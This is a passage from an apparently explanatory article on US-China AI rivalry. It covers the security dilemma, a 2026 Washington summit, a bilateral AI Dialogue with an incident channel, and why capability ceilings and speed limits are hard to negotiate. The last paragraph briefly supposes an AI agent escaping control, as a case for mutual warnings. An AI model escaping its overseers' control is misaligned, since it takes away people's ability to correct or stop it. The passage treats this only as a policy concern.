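Rendall and colleagues also want Washington to avoid provoking a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who believes American leaders mean this has good reason to prepare for the worst. American officials would then see those preparations as proof that China was racing. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

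So far the evidence for such a reaction is mixed. Two years of American talk about winning have not produced a Chinese crash program for AGI, and the chip controls and the release of Mythos seem to have affected Beijing more than speeches have. The controls are probably the strongest provocation, so it is hard to use them to extend the American lead and also keep China calm.

### The Washington summit and the AI Dialogue

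Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, lawmakers and AI executives urged Trump to seek a safety framework with China. In a post before the meeting, Trump ruled out negotiating limits, according to the Los Angeles Times. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

Xi listed AI first among the subjects to discuss. At the White House, he called for AI to remain "under human control" and described healthy competition as "a race of catching up with one another". Trump was partly right about China's position, since Beijing also opposes a general slowdown. But Xi has gone further than Trump by repeatedly calling for safeguards and international rules.

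Most of the practical work happened at a lower level. Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York that week and announced a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", with more meetings to follow. Washington proposed a system for notifying each other and a shared view of common goals and threats. Aalok Mehta of CSIS predicted that the summit would probably produce only a hotline and a promise to keep talking about disputes such as distillation. The result was close to his prediction, as the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November Bessent also announced an understanding with China on human control of military AI, though it doesn't appear in Beijing's record.

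### How the balance affects agreement on limits

An American leader who thinks China is close behind will see any limit on AI as helping China, while one who thinks the lead is large may see no need for a deal. People who want to slow down, like Amodei, still want to lengthen the lead first. If Chinese leaders believe their companies are catching up, as China Daily reports, they have little reason to stop. They may suspect that Washington wants to keep them in second place if they believe they are falling behind.

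Washington would object to a ceiling on how capable AI may become, because it would stop American labs first and let Chinese labs catch up. Beijing would object to a speed limit, such as the one Amodei has proposed for AI that builds its own successors, because it would slow both countries while keeping the American lead. Either limit would also be hard to verify.

Agreements that don't affect who is ahead should be easier to reach. For example, warning each other about an escaped AI agent would help both countries without slowing either one. A channel for reporting such incidents would also give officials some practice at exchanging sensitive information about AI, which they would need before they could enforce a stricter limit.
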